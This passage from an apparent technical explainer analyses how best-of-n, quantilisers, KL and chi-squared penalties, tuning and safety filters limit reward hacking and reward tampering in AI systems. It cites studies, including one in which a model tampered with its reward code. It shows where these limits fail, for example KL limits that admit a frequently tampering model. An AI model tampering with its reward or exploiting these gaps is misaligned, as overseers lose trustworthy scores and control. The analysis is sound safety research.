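| Random pick from the top 10 of 100 draws | 1.0% | 0.82 |
| Random pick from the top 100 of 1,000 draws | 1.0% | 0.87 |
| Exact quantiliser, q = 0.1 | 1.0% | 0.89 |

The computation needed for sampling also limits how small q can be. The system must draw at least 1/q plans for the top fraction q to contain even one, so with q at one in a million it would have to generate and score a million plans for every decision.

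### Best-of-n

Best-of-n draws n plans and keeps the one with the highest score. Developers widely use it to improve a model's answers and to produce training data. It is the direct method with m = 1, so it makes no plan more than n times as likely as under γ. Taylor's guarantee for a proxy with average error k therefore holds with n in place of 1/q, so expected true value is at least the expected proxy score minus k × n.

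The cap of n holds for any rule that returns one of n draws, because the system can return plan a only if at least one draw produces it, and the probability of that is at most n × γ(a). A search over all possible texts has no such cap. One participant in an online discussion expected the most positive of five sampled essays about a company to be reasonable. Searching all texts for the best mix of positivity and likelihood might instead give the word "good" repeated 600 times.

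Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that when no two plans tie, best-of-n returns plan a with probability exactly Fⁿ − Gⁿ, where F is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than a, and G is the probability that it scores strictly lower. With n = 10, a rare plan that scores higher than half of all draws becomes about 50 times less likely than in a single draw, and one at the 90th percentile becomes about 3.9 times as likely. Only plans near the very top approach the tenfold cap.

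If tampering plans always rank first, best-of-n selects one whenever at least one of the n draws is a tampering plan, which has probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to the 1,000 plans, where ε = 0.001.

| n | Probability of tampering | Cap (n × ε) | True success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.36 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1% | 0.68 |
| 41 | 4.0% | 4.1% | 0.86 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10% | 0.81 |
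| 1,000 | 63% | 100% | 0.33 |

True success is highest at n = 41 and then falls as tampering plans appear in more of the lists. Language models show the same rise and fall with ordinary scoring errors. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and used a learned reward model to choose among them. On school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On harder and more varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

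Yu and colleagues reduced the damage by lowering the scores of unusual answers. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and treated a large prediction error as a sign that the reward model was scoring an unfamiliar kind of answer. At n = 512, subtracting this error from the score raised accuracy to 81.1% on the mathematics problems and 11.0% on the harder tasks. Selecting by the error alone gave 22.1% on the harder tasks, so including the reward model's scores lowered accuracy there. The method would help against tampering only if tampering plans produced large prediction errors, but the n-fold cap holds either way.

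### Penalties on average distance

Many developers change the model itself instead of selecting among its outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model on people's judgements of responses and then train the language model to score highly on it. To keep the trained model close to the base model, they usually subtract a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

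KL divergence = sum of Q(a) × ln(Q(a)/γ(a)) over all plans,

where Q(a) is the trained model's probability of producing plan a. The unit is the nat. The sum is an average of ln(Q(a)/γ(a)) over the plans that the trained model produces, so a very large ratio on a few plans can hide behind small ratios on the rest.

Suppose people tamper one time in a million, and a trained model tampers 10% of the time but otherwise behaves exactly like the base model. Its KL divergence is

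0.1 × ln(0.1/0.000001) + 0.9 × ln(0.9) ≈ 1.06 nats.

A quantiliser with q = 0.1 makes every plan it keeps ten times as likely, so its divergence is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Beirami and colleagues prove that the divergence for best-of-n is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which earlier work had treated as the exact value.

| Policy | KL divergence | Largest increase for any plan | Tampering when ε is one in a million |
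|---|---|---|---|
| Tampers 10% of the time, otherwise follows γ | 1.06 nats | 100,000 times | 10% |
| Best of 10 | at most 1.40 nats | 10 times | at most 0.001% |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.1 | 2.30 nats | 10 times | at most 0.001% |

A developer who limited the divergence to 1.1 nats would accept the model that tampers 10% of the time and reject the quantiliser. Making tampering rarer under γ doesn't make the limit much better at excluding that model. If people tampered one time in a trillion, the model would still diverge by only 2.44 nats, while the cap on the quantiliser's tampering would fall by a factor of a million.

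How often a KL-penalised model tampers depends on how much reward tampering earns. If the KL penalty has weight β, the best policy gives each plan a probability proportional to γ(a) × e^(reward/β). Suppose β = 1, every honest plan earns a reward of 1, and the probability of tampering under γ is ε = one in a million. The best policy then tampers 0.8% of the time if tampering earns 10, and 99.4% of the time if it earns 20. The quantiliser's cap on the probability of tampering is the same in both cases because it depends only on how the plans rank by reward.

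### Catastrophic Goodhart

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens when rewards can be extremely large. They write the proxy reward as true value plus an error and ask how quickly large values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, as a power law does.

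Their central theorem says that if the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The proof raises the probability of rewards above some large t to c/t. Those rewards are all larger than t, so they add at least about c to the average. The cost in nats is roughly

(c/t) × ln((c/t) / base probability of exceeding t).

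If c = 10 and the base probability is 1/t³, then at t = 1,000 the policy seeks a huge reward 1% of the time, and its KL divergence from the base policy is about 0.15 nats. At t = one million, the divergence is only about 0.0003 nats, but the average reward still rises by at least 10. If the base probability were e⁻ᵗ instead, the logarithm in the divergence would grow roughly in proportion to t, and the divergence would stay near 10 nats.

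Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models whose reward depends only on the finished text. If true value is light-tailed but the errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, the proxy reward can grow without limit while true value ends up no higher than the base model's. This holds even if the errors are not independent of true value. If true value and the errors are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true value without limit.

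These theorems show that bad policies with a low divergence exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that in ordinary penalised training, reward and divergence would more likely both keep growing, which could also improve true value. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target. A model can then gain more reward by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary responses.

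Another of their theorems considers keeping only plans that score above a threshold, and it resembles El-Mhamdi and Hoang's power-law result. If the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the remaining plans returns to the base model's average as the threshold rises. Quantilising with a very small q may then bring no benefit, though the cap still holds.

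Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two real reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The rewards looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random sequences, which were ambiguous. They then searched for texts that Starling would overrate. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

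This is fairly good evidence that these reward models had no catastrophic errors that were easy to find, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. We can infer little about tampering from it, because a program that overwrites the stored score can set it to any number, whatever the reward model computes from the text. Limiting the reward to a fixed range removes the heavy tail, but this has a drawback where extreme outcomes matter. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a trading system would lose its incentive to avoid huge losses.

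### Limiting the ratio itself

A different penalty does cap each plan. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) replaces KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which depends on the average of Q(a)/γ(a) instead of the average of its logarithm. Averaging the ratio itself penalises a huge increase in the probability of a few plans much more heavily. The table shows the most tampering that each of three kinds of limit permits when ε is one in a million, with each limit just loose enough to allow a quantiliser with q = 0.1.

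| Limit | Most tampering permitted |
|---|---|
| Average of ln(Q(a)/γ(a)) at most 2.30 (KL) | about 20% |
| Average of Q(a)/γ(a) at most 10 (chi-squared) | 0.3% |
| Every Q(a)/γ(a) at most 10 (cap) | 0.001% |

The policy that maximises reward minus β times the chi-squared divergence does better than the middle row suggests. It drops every plan that scores below some level λ and gives each remaining plan a probability of

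γ(a) × (score − λ)/β,

with λ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. If λ were more than β below the lowest score, every plan would become more likely than under γ, which is impossible. No plan can therefore become more than 1 + R/β times as likely, where R is the gap between the highest and lowest scores. For the 1,000 plans with β = 0.06, this cap is 12.5. The policy drops the ordinary plans, tampers about 1.1% of the time and has a true success of 0.89, almost the same as the quantiliser with q = 0.1.

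Huang and colleagues approximate this policy by drawing N samples and accepting each with a probability that depends on its score. In best-of-n, the number of samples determines both how widely the system searches and how much risk it takes. In their method, β sets the risk, so for a fixed β the guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows. On the same mathematics problems that Yu and colleagues used, best-of-n lost accuracy at large N and this method did not. Yu and colleagues object that the method is too conservative because it penalises every unusual answer equally, including good ones, but the limit is meant to do this to guard against unrecognised tampering.

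### Tuning the amount of selection

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, try to find the point at which more selection starts to reduce true reward. Besides best-of-n, they study two variants:

- Soft best-of-n draws n samples and picks one with probability proportional to e^(λ × score), where λ now sets how strongly the draw favours high scores. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no plan becomes more than e^λ times as likely, however large n is.
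- Best-of-Poisson chooses the number of samples at random, as one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. The average number of samples is μ + 1, so that is also the cap.

Khalaf and colleagues replace each score with its percentile under the base model. Best-of-Poisson then nearly matches the best KL-penalised policy, diverging from the base model by at most 0.007 nats more for the same average score. Using percentiles also suggests a way to repair the KL penalty, because the best penalised policy then makes no plan more than about 1/β times as likely as it is under the base model, provided β is well below 1. A plan that tampers with its reward to make it 20 million gets no more credit than any other top-ranked plan. A trained model might still fall short of the best policy, so the cap would hold only approximately.

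Their tuning method, HedgeTune, takes a set of responses with both proxy and true rewards and calculates the n, λ or μ at which average true reward stops rising. It relies on a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, this average has at most one turning point as selection increases. The theorem is too strong as stated. For example, if a response at percentile u has true reward 2 + u − 2u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰, the average is 2.35 for best-of-2, 1.65 for best-of-50 and 1.93 for best-of-1,000. A search that assumes a single peak could settle on the wrong value. The theorem's conclusion holds in simpler cases, such as when true reward rises with the percentile and then falls.

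The experiments fit that simpler pattern. In one, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote 60,000 responses to a single prompt, and Khalaf and colleagues made the true reward fall as the proxy rose among the top-scoring responses. When they did this to only the top 5%, a tuned soft best-of-n earned 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50.

They also trained small reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model, whose scores they treated as the true reward. In some cases they corrupted a quarter of the training labels. They tested the small models on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. Tuning found the peak when true reward rose and then fell. When the proxy always disagreed with the true reward, the best setting was to use the base model unchanged.

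Tuning would probably miss rare tampering. If a model tampers one time in a million, a calibration set of 60,000 responses has a 94% chance of containing no tampering. The tuned n would then reflect only the proxy's ordinary errors and could be large enough to make tampering common.

### Filters before selection

Many systems remove responses that a safety model rejects and then apply best-of-n to the rest. If such a filter caught 90% of tampering plans in the 1,000-plan setting, where ε is 0.001, best-of-100 would tamper about 1% of the time instead of 9.5%. Raising n to 1,000 would bring the rate back to 9.5%, because the larger sample would more often include a tampering plan that the filter missed, and best-of-n would select it.

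Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, prove that selecting an unsafe response can become almost certain as the number of candidates grows. This depends on whether unsafe responses that pass the filter are more common than safe ones at the highest scores. In their toy problem, 39% of candidates are safe and pass, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%. The unsafe candidates have a lower average score but much more variable errors. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate that passes raises the share of unsafe selections from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192. Choosing at random among the candidates that pass keeps the share near 2.3%.

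The effect was smaller in their test with language models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 responses to each of 714 prompts that tried to elicit harmful content. Llama Guard filtered the responses, a reward model called Beaver ranked them, and a separate classifier labelled the selected response as harmful or not. The share of selected responses classified as harmful rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256.

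When a different reward model, Skywork, ranked the same responses, the share fell to 6.8% instead. With either model, 1.6% of selections were harmful because no safe response had passed the filter. The other harmful selections occurred because a harmful response outranked the safe ones, which happened in 11.7% of selections with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. More selection is therefore not always more dangerous, since a good ranking can place harmful responses that passed the filter below safe ones.

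Wachi and colleagues also tested a chi-squared limit like Huang's, applied after the filter. The limit bounds the damage from a bad ranking, and when Beaver ranked the responses, it kept the harmful share closer to that of a random choice. With Skywork, the harmful share was 8.7%, compared with 6.8% for plain best-of-n, because the limit made less use of a helpful ranking.

Filtering had a similar weakness in the robot study, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering*. The researchers added errors to the predictor that scored candidate actions, then kept only the actions it predicted to be safe. As the number of candidates rose from 5 to 75, the number of decisions that selected an actually unsafe action rose from 95 to 161. The predictor had rated all of those actions as safe, so no rule based on it alone could have removed them.

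### Guarding against costs that can be learned

Sampling takes too much computation when q is very small, and designers may want the system to search for a good plan instead of sampling at random. One proposal from an online discussion of quantilising would allow such a search by weakening the guarantee. Taylor's bound on hidden costs holds for every possible cost function, but under the proposal it would only have to hold for those that a trained model could learn and compute efficiently.

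Developers could then train two models against each other. One proposes plans, and the other, an adversary, looks for a cost function under which those plans are more than 1/q times as costly as plans from γ. A participant in the discussion described a betting version that needs no explicit cost function. The adversary sees a plan that is equally likely to come from the AI or from γ, and may bet that it came from the AI. With q = 0.1, it could win £1 if right and lose £10 if wrong.

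Suppose the AI tampers 5% of the time and people tamper 0.1% of the time. An adversary that bets whenever it sees tampering makes an average profit of

½ × (0.05 × £1 − 0.001 × £10) = £0.02

per plan. Training the AI to prevent such profits pushes its tampering down to 1%, where the adversary breaks even. This is the quantiliser's cap, and the AI doesn't have to draw thousands of samples for each decision. The method also resembles existing ways of training a system to imitate demonstrations, so developers could try it with familiar tools.

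The protection is limited by how well the adversary can tell plans apart. Suppose a tampering plan looks to the adversary like routine maintenance, which people carry out 5% of the time. With q = 0.1, the adversary can then only cap the probability of the whole group at 50%, and every one of those plans could be tampering. Exact quantilising would protect against this even if nobody could tell the difference. The proposal also assumes that training finds a strong adversary, which the bound doesn't guarantee.

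### Where the cap fails in practice, and what researchers have tested

Best-of-n, its soft and Poisson variants and filtered best-of-n all keep a cap, because they return one of a limited number of draws from the base model. RLHF with a KL penalty on raw rewards has no comparable cap. Training a model to imitate the results of best-of-n, as Llama 2's developers did, can also remove the cap. The new model's small errors can add tampering plans that were in none of the draws, and another round of selection multiplies the caps. The proof also doesn't cover search methods that use earlier scores to decide what to generate next, because their candidates no longer follow γ.

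Repeated selection is a further problem for agents. The robot controller chose among up to 75 candidates every five control steps, in episodes of up to 200 steps. With 40 choices, the cap for a whole episode is 75⁴⁰, or about 10⁷⁵, which is too large to rule anything out.

The experiments by Yu, Khalaf, Wachi and their colleagues, like the robot study, tested selection when a scorer or filter made mistakes. The model could not interfere with the scorer in any of them. The gridworld of Everitt and colleagues comes closer to reward tampering because it included a tile that corrupted the observed reward, but its quantilisers drew from a list of tiles rather than a language model's plans.

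Researchers could test the guarantee directly with a model like the one in Anthropic's 2024 study, which tampered with its reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials. If they drew ten attempts at a time and kept the one with the highest recorded reward, at most about 1.4% of the kept attempts should involve tampering. A clearly higher rate would mean that the draws no longer followed the base distribution they had measured.
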